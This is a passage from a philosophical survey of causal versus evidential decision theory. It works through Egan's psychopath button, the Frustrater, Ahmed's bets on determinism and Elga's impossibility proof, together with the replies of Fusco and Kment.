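As in Bomb, CDT's verdict depends on how Omega makes its prediction. If Omega simulates the player whenever the coin lands heads, someone who hears "tails" may be a simulation in a world where it landed heads. If her credence in that possibility is 1/2 and she cares about the real player's money, she should pay according to CDT too, since the expected value of paying is $4,950 higher than that of refusing. If Omega predicts her choice without creating anyone who could mistake herself for the real player, then according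 to CDT, she should keep her $100.

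## The psychopath button and the Frustrater

In the baseball case, CDT's advice after an announcement depended on which bet the bettor expected to place. The philosopher Andy Egan described a simpler case of this kind in 2007.

Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. *Egan and Agents*, a later paper on the case, quotes Egan's verdict that "It's irrational for Paul to press" and reports that informal polls of philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly supported it.

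Suppose that not pressing is worth 0 to Paul. Pressing is worth +10 if he is sane and −90 if he is a psychopath, since it then kills him. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 given that he presses and 0.05 given that he doesn't. EDT gives

V(press) = 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−90) = −85
V(not press) = 0

and recommends leaving the button alone. For CDT there are two dependency hypotheses, that Paul is a psychopath and that he isn't, and pressing has no effect on which is true. If his credence in the first is c, then

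U(press) = 10(1 − c) − 90c = 10 − 100c

and CDT recommends pressing only if c is below 0.1.

Egan's story doesn't state c. *Egan and Agents* assumes that Paul thinks he is very unlikely to be a psychopath, and CDT then tells him to press. But his credence that he is a psychopath depends on b, his credence that he will press:

c = 0.95b + 0.05(1 − b) = 0.05 + 0.9b
U(press) = 5 − 90b

If Paul thinks there is a 2% chance that he will press, pressing scores 3.2, and if he thinks there is a 50% chance, it scores −40. The cutoff is 5/90, or about 5.6%, so CDT recommends pressing only if Paul is more than 94% sure that he won't.

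A critic can build the case around that Paul. According to *Egan and Agents*, CDT goes wrong by making him disregard news he would get by pressing, even though that news is relevant to what pressing would cause. Lewis complained that EDT behaves like an ostrich, but here the causalist seems to be the one ignoring the news. Susan gains nothing by giving up cigarettes, but if Paul is a psychopath, he gains by leaving the button alone, because pressing it would kill him.

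EDT's recommendation also depends on details. Suppose a psychiatrist has examined Paul so thoroughly that his credence in being a psychopath is 0.02 whether or not he presses the button. Pressing then scores 8 under both theories, so both recommend it. The figure of 0.95 also doesn't follow from facts about other people who press such buttons. If they press because they don't mind killing, and Paul would press only because he had calculated that it was best, his pressing would be weaker evidence than theirs. The case requires that even someone who reasons his way to pressing is probably a psychopath.

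### Whether CDT really recommends pressing

*On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* argues that Egan rejects CDT's advice under a description of the situation inconsistent with the one CDT used. CDT recommends pressing the button to a man who is more than 90% sure that he is sane. A reader who finds this absurd may be picturing a man who has decided to press and now thinks he is almost certainly a psychopath. CDT would advise that man not to press. If so, the reader is judging CDT's recommendation in one completion of the problem by what the man believes in another.

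But a critic can avoid this mistake by keeping b at 0.02 throughout. Paul already knows that he would want to change his mind as soon as he decided to press, and CDT still tells him to press. *On an alleged counter-example* accepts that CDT can recommend an act that looks worse than an alternative once the agent has decided on it, and that this is a problem for an account of how people form intentions.

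Bales (2020) thinks that Egan's objection fails on a certain view of what an agent's options are, if one also accepts Michael Bratman's account of intentions. If Paul's options are decisions, as they were for the smokers who could only try not to smoke, a decision to press that he expects to abandon a moment later may not get the button pressed.

Not every evidentialist thinks the case helps EDT. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem and similar cases don't already refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. A two-boxer has agreed to disregard what her choice indicates about the opaque box, so it would be odd for her to object when Paul disregards what pressing indicates about him. She can reply that taking both boxes still looks best after she has decided to do it, while pressing the button no longer looks best once Paul has decided to press it.

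### Deliberation until the scores are equal

Many causalists answer that Paul shouldn't act on credences he is about to revise. Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce each developed a version of CDT in which an agent rescores her acts as she learns which way she is leaning. (Huttegger's defence of EDT uses a similar model.)

Suppose that Paul's credence that he will press, b, starts at 0.02. Pressing then scores 3.2, so he leans towards it and b rises. If b reaches 0.2, his credence that he is a psychopath, c, is 0.23 and pressing scores −13, so he leans away from it. If his adjustments are small enough, he settles at a b of about 0.056, where c is 0.1 and both acts score 0. He reaches the same state if he starts 90% sure that he will press.

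This improves on the simple version of CDT, because the advice to Paul no longer depends on an arbitrary starting credence. It also means that CDT rates pressing as no worse than not pressing, but doesn't recommend it.

Egan's supporters, however, think pressing is irrational, and the settled state still permits it. Imagine 1,800 separate worlds, each with a Paul in this state. If the credences are accurate, 100 of the Pauls press, and 95 of those are psychopaths and die. Those who press average −85. CDT's score of 0 for pressing is the average that all 1,800 would get if something made them all press, since only 180 of them are psychopaths. A causalist can say that 0 is the right figure for a man who doesn't yet know what he will do. But a Paul who presses because of that figure ignores the fact that 95% of the Pauls who press die, and most people would still call that foolish.

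Another option is to deny that the settled state permits either act. Schwarz describes the idea that decision theory should primarily recommend a state of decision or indecision, and that an agent facing an unstable problem should be undecided. It then matters what happens if the agent stays undecided. If the button does nothing until Paul presses it, his indecision keeps him alive. If it will go off at noon unless he cancels it, indecision could kill him. Egan's story includes no deadline.

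The two mistakes Paul could make are also very unequal. If he becomes sure that he will press, he will think that not pressing would be 85 better. If he becomes sure that he won't, he will think that pressing would be only 5 better. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, both cities look almost equally bad. If Death is infallible and travelling costs nothing, EDT is indifferent between them, and Solomon considers this sensible in *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated*. Because Paul's possible mistakes are unequal, deliberation makes him 94% confident that he won't press, but the two acts still get the same score.

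*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a case that raises the same difficulty without anyone dying. A player must choose a red box, a green box or a transparent box containing £100. A demon has predicted her choice and filled the other two boxes accordingly:

| | Demon predicts red | Demon predicts green | Demon predicts transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
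| Transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

Green looks best if the player leans towards red and worst if she leans towards green. Suppose she starts with equal credence in the three predictions and trusts the demon completely. Deliberation then leads her to a credence of 2/3 that she will take red and 1/3 that she will take green, at which point both have an expected payoff of £110. But if the demon is right, taking red earns £120 and taking green earns £70, so EDT recommends red. CDT has ruled out the certain £100 but still permits green.

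### The Frustrater

In Paul's case, CDT recommends not pressing if b is above 0.056. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019), describe a case in which no such assumption produces the act they consider rational. A player can take box A, box B or an envelope. The envelope contains $40, and the boxes, which are opaque, contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater divided the $100 yesterday, after forecasting her choice:

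| | Forecast: box A | Forecast: box B | Forecast: envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Let p, q and r be her credences that the Frustrater forecast box A, box B and the envelope. Then

U(box A) = 100q + 50r
U(box B) = 100p + 50r
U(box A) + U(box B) = 100(p + q + r) = 100

Since the two scores add up to 100, at least one is 50 or more, and the envelope scores only 40. CDT therefore never recommends the envelope, whatever precise credences the player has. If she is sure she will take the envelope, she should expect $50 in each box, so CDT recommends taking a box. If she deliberates as Paul did, she ends up equally confident of taking A and B, each of which then scores 50.

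Spencer and Wells hold that a rational player must take the envelope, and EDT also recommends it. Suppose the forecast is right 90% of the time about people who take a box. Even in the best case for the player, where every mistaken forecast is for the other box, taking a box has an expected value of only $10. EDT recommends the envelope whenever this accuracy is above 60%, however the mistakes are distributed. The Frustrater's accuracy about people who take the envelope doesn't matter, because they get $40 either way.

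The story needs much less filling in than Egan's. CDT rules out the envelope whatever the player expects herself to choose, and EDT favors it as long as the predictor is at least moderately accurate. If the Frustrater can predict choices made for any reason, she also doesn't have to wonder, as Paul does, whether unusual reasons would make her choice weaker evidence.

Players' winnings are also harder for a causalist to explain away here than in Newcomb's problem. Borchert (2023), *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, compares a typical envelope-taker, who can choose among $40, $50 and $50, with a typical box-taker, who can choose among $40, $0 and $100. The box-taker could win more but usually leaves with nothing, so worse opportunities don't explain her poverty. Borchert adds that a Frustrater can't be reliable if the boxes are transparent, because any sensible player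 would take the option with the most money. Causalists therefore can't raise a counterpart to their objection in Newcomb's problem, that the argument from winnings would also favour one-boxing when the boxes are transparent.

The advice can still change if the player is able to randomize. If she chooses between the boxes by tossing a coin whose outcome the Frustrater can't foresee, she gets $50 on average whatever the forecast was, and both theories rank this above the envelope. Spencer and Wells therefore assume that she can't randomize, or that the Frustrater detects and severely punishes people who do.

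CDT's advice also changes if she first decides whether to give up the envelope and then, if she does, which box to take. She expects whichever box she picks to be empty, so CDT recommends keeping the envelope at the first step. Spencer and Wells reply that this is a different problem and that CDT is still wrong about the original one. They are right, and it is a difficulty for CDT that its advice depends on whether the choice is split in two when the money and the forecast are the same.

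*Frustration and Delay* uses this difference. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000 and the other nothing. A player can take either box now, or take $1,000 now and choose a box in five minutes. A brain scan has already forecast which box she will choose. If the money is in the box she was not forecast to choose, then under CDT she should decline the $1,000. By her present credences, at least one box has an expected value of $500,000 or more if she takes it now, but if she waits, she expects to pick the empty one.

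The player's attitude to risk matters too, because the proof assumes that utility rises in proportion to money. If her utility is instead the square root of the number of dollars, the envelope has a utility of about 6.3, while a box that is equally likely to contain $0 or $100 has an expected utility of only 5. CDT can then recommend the envelope. But this reply works only against the version with dollars, since a critic can restore the proof by treating the figures in the table as utilities. Solomon argues that the Frustrater poses no problem for CDT beyond those that cases like Death in Damascus already raise.

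Spencer and Wells also suggest a realistic case with the same structure. A commuter can take a ferry or either of two highways. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but she doesn't know which is which. Commuters tend to think alike, so if she takes a highway, it is probably the slow one. This case doesn't quite match the Frustrater. Suppose the ferry takes 45 minutes, the fast highway 40 and the slow one 90. If she thinks the highways are equally likely to be slow, she expects either to take 65 minutes, so CDT recommends the ferry. To match the Frustrater, the highways would have to be faster than the ferry on average, for example by taking 20 and 60 minutes.

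### Taking the envelope and both boxes

Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, so they need to explain why CDT is right about Newcomb's problem and wrong about the Frustrater. The usual argument for two-boxing is that an agent should never choose an act if another act is better in every state she can't affect. They reject this principle because of a variant of the Frustrater they call the Semi-Frustrater. A player presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and receives what is in the box of that colour. The predictor has put $100 in the box it expected her not to choose and nothing in the other. Its predictions are 90% reliable when she uses her right hand but only 50% reliable when she uses her left. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5.

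For either button, pressing with the right hand pays $5 more wherever the money is, so CDT never recommends using the left. But right-handed presses earn $15 on average, compared with $50 for left-handed presses, so EDT recommends using the left hand, and Spencer and Wells agree.

A one-boxer may object that someone who gives up $5 here should also be willing to give up $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells point out that every player of the Semi-Frustrater has the same $105 available, whereas one-boxers usually have far more available than two-boxers. Their main reply relies on "stable access". An agent has stable access to a quantity, such as CDT's score, if she can know which act maximizes it and could still know this on the supposition that she performs that act. In Newcomb's problem, a player can know that taking both boxes will earn more than taking one would, and she can still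 know this on the supposition that she takes both. In the Frustrater, no act has the highest CDT score on the supposition that the player performs it, so Spencer and Wells hold that these scores don't determine what she should do.

The same condition fails in Paul's case. That condition explains why someone might follow CDT in Newcomb's problem but not when she faces the button, but a player without stable access still needs another way to choose. Spencer and Wells suggest that she should maximize the most causally detailed expected value to which she has stable access, and they leave the full theory for another paper. It remains hard to defend both taking the envelope in the Frustrater case and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Borchert and Spencer's *Newcomb, Frustrated* combines the two problems into one case to show this difficulty.

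### Evidence too unspecific for a precise credence

The proof that CDT rejects the envelope assumes that the player has a precise credence in each forecast. Borchert argues that she may not be justified in forming one. He borrows an example from Elga in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It would be ridiculous to insist on an exact probability that the next item will be toothpaste. Borchert calls evidence unspecific if it doesn't justify a precise credence.

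Evidence can support a precise conditional credence in a proposition without supporting a precise unconditional one. In an example from the philosopher Scott Sturgeon, a box holds an unknown number of coloured balls, exactly three of which are blue, and one of the blue balls has a red spot. The probability that a ball drawn from the box has a red spot given that it is blue is 1/3, but there is no obvious figure for the unconditional probability. Similarly, a player can learn from the Frustrater's record how likely box A is to be empty given that she takes it, without learning how likely it is to be empty unconditionally. EDT needs only the conditional probability, so it still recommends the envelope. CDT needs the unconditional one, so Borchert concludes that it recommends nothing and doesn't call the envelope irrational.

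CDT would reject the envelope whatever credences the agent had, but Borchert considers it a fallacy to infer that CDT should reject it when she has none, because the box that beats the envelope isn't always the same one. Suppose a player can take $99 for certain or choose one of two boxes, only one of which contains $100. One of the boxes is better than the $99 wherever the $100 is, but it would be silly to conclude that she shouldn't take the $99. The comparison is imperfect because CDT recommends the $99 if she thinks the boxes are equally likely to contain the $100, whereas no precise credences would make CDT recommend the Frustrater's envelope.

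A player could also try to work out the forecast from what she expects to do. Joyce would have her deliberate until she is as confident of taking A as of taking B, and then be indifferent between them. Borchert objects that the player would be treating the likelihood of her own choice as a reason for or against it. Joyce agrees that this would be fallacious, but says the player's reason is her belief about where the money is. Borchert answers that this belief depends on her belief about what she will do, though he doesn't consider this reply decisive.

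Borchert's own view has an awkward consequence. Suppose a friendly predictor puts $100 in a black box if it forecasts that a player will take black, or $10 in a silver box if it forecasts silver, and leaves the other box empty. Borchert thinks she should take black even if she starts out overwhelmingly confident that only the silver box has money in it. He admits that this is counterintuitive, but expects her confidence to change once she sees that black is the more reasonable choice.

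Borchert challenges critics to describe a version of the case in which only the envelope is rational and the player has precise, stable credences that her evidence justifies. This is hard because some ways of filling in the details make it rational to take a box. If a friend has looked inside box A and found it empty, the player should take box B. If the Frustrater tossed a coin to place the $100, each box has an expected value of $50, and she should take one of them.

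A fuller record might meet the challenge. Suppose the Frustrater forecast box A for 45% of past players, box B for 45% and the envelope for 10%, and was right about 90% of those who took A and 90% of those who took B. A player who sees herself as typical can adopt 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 as her credences in the three forecasts. Each box then has an expected value of $50 under CDT, although nine in ten people who take one find it empty. Her credences would change if she took account of a leaning towards one box, but Borchert wants her to set aside how likely she is to choose each act. If she does, her credences stay the same.

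Even where Borchert's reply works, it leaves CDT recommending nothing, which is a failure if the envelope is the only rational choice. CDT's formula also recommends nothing in Newcomb's problem if the player has no precise credence about the million. Borchert suggests adding a rule that one act is better than another if it has the higher score under every possible credence. This rule recovers two-boxing but doesn't help with the Frustrater, for which he considers rules that apply to a range of credences.

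One such rule, due to Levi, permits an act only if it scores highest under at least one credence in the range. It forbids the envelope, for the reason already given. Another rule, Γ-maximin, recommends the act whose lowest possible score is highest. If the player's evidence leaves every credence open, each box could score as little as $0, so the rule recommends the envelope. It also recommends that Paul not press if his credence that he is a psychopath could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.95, since pressing could score −85. But Γ-maximin sometimes recommends refusing new information, and its recommendations depend on how wide the range is. If the player is sure that the Frustrater forecast a box, and her credence that it was A lies between 0.45 and 0.55, each box scores at least $45, so Γ-maximin rejects the envelope, as Levi's rule does.

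## Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

Ahmed's best-known cases against CDT require only an agent who believes in determinism, the view that the state of the world at any time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Many sensible people believe this, so these cases are harder to dismiss as too strange to matter than Paul's button or the Frustrater's boxes.

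Ahmed set out one of these cases in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft from 2010. Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P. She takes one bet by raising her hand and the other by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. These are her winnings and losses:

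| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | +$10 | −$1 |
| Lower her hand | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie is certain that determinism is true. If she lowers her hand, the distant past must have determined that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. So V(lower) = 1 and V(raise) = −1, and EDT recommends lowering her hand.

For CDT, the dependency hypotheses are that P is true and that P is false, because nothing she does now affects the world in 10 million BC. If her credence in P is p, then

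U(raise) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
U(lower) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising comes out $9 ahead for every p, so CDT recommends it.

This looks like terrible advice, because Suzie knows beforehand that everyone who raises a hand loses a dollar and everyone who lowers one wins a dollar. A bookmaker could repeat the offer and take as much money as he liked from a follower of CDT. Ahmed adds that, on the usual causal understanding of her options, raising her hand amounts to a bet that pays $10 if something breaks the laws of nature in the next five minutes and loses $1 otherwise. He tried the case on people in philosophy seminars and pubs, and they all preferred lowering. The causalists among them insisted that CDT must recommend lowering too.

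They might have been less sure if Ahmed had presented the payoffs differently. Suppose Suzie pays $10 to play Newcomb's problem, with $9 in the transparent box and $11 in the opaque one if P is true. One-boxing then pays the same as lowering her hand, and two-boxing pays the same as raising it. The entry fee turns the two-boxer's smaller winnings into a loss, but she pays it whatever she does. Someone who would take both boxes against an infallible predictor therefore has little reason to lower her hand. Ahmed considers the comparison with Newcomb's problem and replies that his case convinces more people and is harder to dismiss as science fiction, noting that he has friends who believe in both determinism and free choice.

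Schwarz doesn't share Ahmed's intuition about this bet. He also complains that Ahmed first describes P as the proposition that the past *causes* the agent to lower her hand. That proposition is partly about what she does now, so she might be able to influence it. Ahmed's careful version avoids this problem by making P depend only on the state of the world at the earlier date.

Ahmed has a further version for people who reject determinism. Let Q describe a past state that is 80% likely to have existed if Suzie lowers her hand and 20% likely if she raises it. Raising pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise. Lowering pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. CDT recommends raising because it is $2 better whether or not Q is true, even though V(raise) = −0.2 and V(lower) = 0.2. But in this version neither act guarantees a loss. The case is just Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor,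 so a two-boxer can comfortably accept CDT's advice.

### What would have been different

CDT's calculation for Suzie used the same p for both acts. Whether that is right depends on what would have been different if she had acted otherwise. Suppose she lowers her hand. The past and the laws together entail that she does, so if she had raised it, at least one of them would apparently have been different, but Ahmed's story doesn't specify which.

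Lewis answered that the past would have been the same until just before she acted, when a tiny exception to the actual laws would have occurred, perhaps the firing of one extra neuron. P would still have been true, since it concerns only 10 million BC and the actual laws, and Suzie would have won $10. So CDT recommends raising.

Others, including the philosopher Cian Dorr, think that the laws would have held without exception and the past would have been slightly different all the way back. P would then have been false if she had raised her hand and true if she had lowered it. A version of CDT that uses this account gives U(raise) = −1 and U(lower) = 1, and agrees with EDT. The same scores follow from the theory that an act causes whatever remains correlated with it when a free agent controls the act. Ahmed answers that if determinism is true, this theory implies that everything people do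 causes events in the distant past, and he doubts that it is still a theory of causation.

The choice between changing the past and changing the laws also matters in another of Ahmed's cases, a bet on the laws themselves. Let D be the proposition that a particular deterministic theory, such as Newtonian mechanics, holds without exception. Suzie is 90% confident of D whatever she does. She can assert D by raising her hand or deny it by keeping her hand down. She wants only to be right, which is worth 1. EDT gives asserting D a value of 0.9 and denying it a value of 0.1, and surely she should assert it.

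On Lewis's account, CDT instead recommends denying D. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to assert D or deny it. Then there is a 45% probability that D is true and she asserts it, and a 45% probability that D is true and she denies it. If she had asserted D in the second case, a small exception to the laws would have made it false, so U(assert) is only 0.45. Denying D would have been correct in the first case, because a similar exception would have made D false, and in the 10% of cases where D is false anyway. (This assumes that a false D would still have been false if she had acted otherwise.) So U(deny) = 0.55. The difference is 0.1, her credence that D is false, and it stays the same however likely she thinks she is to assert D.

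A causalist might hope to hold both the past and the laws fixed. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren consider the philosopher Daniel Nolan's account, on which the relevant alternatives include impossible worlds. On this account, if Suzie had acted otherwise, the past and the laws would both have been the same, even though together they rule out her acting otherwise. Gallow tries to preserve both with a theory based on interventions. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* explains that theory and then disputes it.

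CDT's advice under the three accounts is:

| If she had acted otherwise | Bet on the past | Bet on the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Same past, small exception to the laws | Raise her hand | Deny D |
| Same laws, different past | Lower her hand | Assert D |
| Same past and laws, in an impossible world | Raise her hand | Assert D |

Holding the laws fixed and letting the past vary with Suzie's choice gives the intuitive answer to both bets. But Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, shows how to construct a bet that this account gets wrong too. The new bet keeps Suzie's payoffs but replaces P with the proposition that the laws, whatever they are, together with the state the world was *actually* in at noon yesterday, determine that she lowers her hand. If the laws would have been the same whatever she did, this proposition would have had the same truth value whatever she did. CDT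 then favors raising her hand by the same $9 margin, although she is still certain to lose a dollar if she does.

A critic who states the bet therefore has to specify whether "actual" applies to the past or to the laws. CDT has to supply everything else that is missing. Someone describing a case can stipulate whether Ruth has looked at her barometer, but not what would have been different if a determined act had not occurred. A causalist needs a general answer to that question, and each simple answer leads to trouble in at least one of these bets.

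Another response is to exclude impossible outcomes from the calculation. Suzie knows she can't raise her hand and win, so she could delete the $10 and the −$10 from her table. Ahmed objects that CDT as usually stated gives both outcomes some weight, because before choosing she has some credence that P is true and some that it is false. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, therefore revise the theory to ignore an outcome if the agent is certain that reaching it by that act would break the laws. Under their version, raising her hand has a value of −1 and lowering it has a value of 1.

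Kment gets around this revision by adding a coin. Somebody tossed it yesterday, and Suzie's credence that it landed tails is 0.6. If she raises her hand, she wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. She knows that raising her hand makes P certain to be false, so she wins only with heads, a probability of 0.4. Lowering it wins with probability 0.6. But the laws allow her to win or lose with either act, so the revised theory has nothing to ignore, and it gives

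U(raise) = p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.6p
U(lower) = 0.6p

It recommends the act with the lower chance of winning.

### Elga's proof

These arguments deal with versions of CDT one at a time, so some new version might still handle every case. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that no theory in a large class can. He calls a theory suppositional if it scores each act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it. EDT and the standard versions of CDT are all suppositional, but they differ in how supposing an act changes the agent's credences.

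Elga gives two cases with the same acts and the same starting credences. In "Betting on the laws", the agent raises her hand to endorse D and keeps it down to deny D, as Suzie did. In "Newcomb on the past", the agent cares about H, the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. The truth of H is worth a large amount M to her, and keeping her hand down is worth a small amount T. Keeping it down is better by T whether or not H is true, and she can't influence H, so the argument for taking two boxes applies.

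He shows that these three claims are inconsistent:

- **Bet:** the first case is possible, and anyone in it who is more than 50% confident of D should endorse D.
- **Two-box:** the second case is possible, and anyone in it should keep her hand down.
- **Suppositional:** some suppositional theory gives the correct advice in all such cases.

In the proof, P↑ denotes her credences on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P↓ denotes her credences on the supposition that she keeps it down.

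1. If D is true and she raises her hand, H must be true. So P↑(D) ≤ P↑(H).
2. By Two-box, M × P↑(H) must be less than M × P↓(H) + T, however large M is and however small T is. So P↑(H) ≤ P↓(H).
3. If H is true and she keeps her hand down, D must be false. So P↓(H) ≤ P↓(not D).
4. By Bet, endorsing D must score higher than denying it. So P↓(not D) < P↑(D).

Putting these together, P↑(D) is less than itself, which is impossible.

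Elga has a related result about what an agent can hold fixed. Suppose her credences in D and in H stay the same whichever act she supposes. Step 1 then implies that her credence in H is at least as high as her credence in D. The same reasoning about keeping her hand down implies that her credence that H is false is also at least as high as her credence in D. If she is 90% confident of D, she would have to be at least 90% confident that H is true and at least 90% confident that it is false. So nobody more than 50% confident of D can hold both D and H fixed. Schwarz had made the underlying point in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014): CDT tells agents to hold fixed whatever they can't influence, but a determinist can't hold fixed both the past and the laws while varying what she does.

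The proof doesn't show which claim is false. Evidentialists give up Two-box and keep the other two. A causalist could also give up Two-box by adopting Dorr's account of what would have been different, and say that the advice seems odd only because hardly anyone cares about the state of the world in 1900. Bales has some sympathy for rejecting Bet on the ground that if laws just summarize what happens, people's choices may influence what the laws are. Ralph Wedgwood's "benchmark theory" isn't suppositional and is consistent with the other two claims, but it has problems of its own. Elga, a causalist, finds all three claims attractive and doesn't choose which to reject.

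### Credences that change with the decision

*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2024) defends CDT by treating the laws of nature as a predictor. A determinist is certain that the true laws, given the initial conditions, correctly predict her choice. She doesn't know the prediction, but she can learn about it from which option she is leaning toward, as in the models of deliberation that causalists apply to Paul's button.

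In Fusco's illustration, a resident of Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that the resident would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that the resident would go. The resident is 75% confident that she will stay and that the predictor foresaw this. The expected value is then $7.50 for staying and $3.75 for going, so the resident leans towards staying and becomes more confident that the $10 is in Hoboken.

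Now suppose the same traveller, with the same starting credences, faces a different offer. The predictor has put $20 in the traveller's bank account if the forecast was Hoboken, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. This is a Newcomb problem, so CDT recommends going to Secaucus for the $5. As the traveller becomes sure that she will go there, she becomes sure that the predictor forecast Secaucus. She reaches a different conclusion about the forecast than before because the prizes are different.

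Fusco says the same about Elga's agent, who can become confident of H as she decides to endorse D in one case, and confident that H is false as she decides to keep her hand down in the other. Elga's proof shows that no single set of credences supports both choices at the moment of acting, but it doesn't rule out one person starting with the same credences in both cases and choosing differently.

If she faces both cases at once, adding their payoffs gives a new problem. Suppose being right about D is worth $2,000 and keeping her hand down is worth $1,000. Keeping it down is no longer better in every state, so CDT need not recommend it. Fusco's version of CDT permits any act that still looks best as the agent becomes certain she will perform it, and here it permits raising her hand. If being right about D is worth only $100, this version recommends keeping her hand down.

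This answers the argument from shared starting credences. But Elga's other result concerns a single moment, so changing credences over time doesn't avoid it. Fusco tries to stay neutral on whether the past or the laws would have been different, and points out that CDT can advise the traveller without settling this, even if the traveller is certain of determinism. The bet on D, however, requires settling it. On Lewis's account, denying D scores 0.1 higher than asserting it, however confident Suzie becomes that she will assert it, so deliberation leads her to deny it. Fusco grants that Suzie should endorse D, but CDT doesn't recommend this until something rules out the small exception.

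Fusco's approach doesn't help with Suzie's bet on the past either. Raising her hand scores $9 more at every stage of her deliberation, so she ends up certain that she will raise it and lose a dollar.

### Kment's combination of the two theories

Kment thinks CDT goes wrong by asking what would happen in worlds that contradict facts the agent can't affect. In his view, she should score each act on the assumption that those facts allow it. Let w be her credence, on that assumption, that facts beyond her influence determine what she does. Then an act's score is

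w × (its EDT score if they determine it) + (1 − w) × (its CDT score if they don't)

Suzie is certain of determinism, so w is 1 for both acts, and Kment agrees with EDT that she should lower her hand. Someone certain that nothing beyond her influence determines her choice should follow CDT.

On this view, a description of Newcomb's problem has to state whether the player believes in determinism. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the player thinks the million is as likely to be there as not. If she is certain that the past leaves her a 0.0001 chance of doing the less likely act, one-boxing scores 500,000 and two-boxing scores 501,000. If she is certain that the past determines her choice, the scores are 990,000 and 11,000. It seems odd that such a small difference in her beliefs changes the scores so much. Kment answers that under determinism, the past allows an act only if she performs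 it. Assuming that one-boxing is possible therefore means assuming that she one-boxes, which makes her almost certain of the million.

The change is even more sudden than this comparison suggests. Suppose the player is unsure whether determinism is true and thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two either way. With the figures above, Kment's theory recommends one box as soon as her credence in determinism is above about 0.2%. Few people who have thought about the subject could honestly claim to be more than about 99.8% sure that determinism is false. So although Kment keeps CDT for choices that nothing determines, a two-boxer who adopted his theory would nearly always have to take one box.

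His theory also gives surprising advice about some bets on the laws. Suppose Suzie knows that exactly one of these is true:

| Possibility | Her credence |
|---|---|
| L is a true deterministic law, and the past determines that she denies L | 0.6 |
| L is a true deterministic law, and the past determines that she asserts L | 0.1 |
| L is false, and she has a 1/7 chance of asserting it | 0.3 |

She is 70% confident of L and would remain so given either act, so EDT recommends asserting it. Kment tells her to ignore the possibilities that make up the 0.6 when she evaluates asserting L, because in them the past rules out that act. Her probability of being right is then 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. When she evaluates denying L, she ignores the 0.1, and her probability of being right is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3, so Kment says she should deny L. He finds this plausible on reflection, but it is hard to see why someone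 who wants only to state the truth should deny something she is 70% sure of and will still be 70% sure of afterwards.

### Whether Suzie has a choice

A causalist might instead reject the cases as incoherent. Ahmed gives Suzie two options, but she believes that the past and the laws exclude one of them. According to this objection, if she can do only one thing, she has no choice for a decision theory to guide.

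But she doesn't know which act they exclude. If Billy could prove to her that P was true, she would know that she was going to lower her hand, and she would have nothing left to decide. As the story stands, she has no forecast to defy, unlike someone who has read on her fridge whether she will drink coffee. Whichever act she chooses, the past will turn out to have determined it. This isn't contradictory, and neither is an infallible predictor with an opaque box.

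Ahmed uses "free" in a thin sense, on which an agent is free only if CDT should tell her what to do. Anyone who thinks determinism rules out even this freedom has to say the same about every choice a determinist makes. A determinist choosing between tea and coffee is certain that the past and the laws exclude one of them, but she deliberates anyway. If that made her deliberation pointless, evidence for determinism would also be evidence that decision theory applies to nobody.

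The objection could be limited to bets like Suzie's. The things a tea drinker cares about, such as whether the tea is stale, would usually be the same if a neuron had fired differently or the distant past had been slightly different. But Suzie's winnings depend on the facts that would have to be different for her to act differently. Williamson and Sandgren explore the view that a bet on the laws isn't a genuine decision, because CDT needs hypotheses that don't depend on the agent's acts and there are none in this bet. That is a real difference between Suzie and the tea drinker, but it concerns what CDT can calculate. Suzie still has to do something with her hand, and most people think they know what she should do.

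The philosopher James Joyce takes a different line about an agent who is highly confident of a deterministic law but not certain of it. If the law is true, he argues, she doesn't really have a choice, so she should compare her acts only on the assumption that it is false. On that assumption she can affect neither the past nor P, and raising her hand is better. Kment replies with a bet on determinism itself:

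| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | +$1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against determinism | −$1,000,000 | +$1 |

Joyce's reasoning implies that someone who is nearly certain of determinism should ignore the first column and bet against determinism to gain a dollar, which can't be right.

Fusco has more sympathy for Joyce, but adds that even if one of an agent's acts is impossible, she can still choose which act she justifiably believes to be the impossible one. Fusco suggests that someone who couldn't do even that might not be facing a decision. Suzie can do it, because if she decides to lower her hand, she will conclude that raising it was never possible and that she has won a dollar.

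## When a faulty case still counts against a theory

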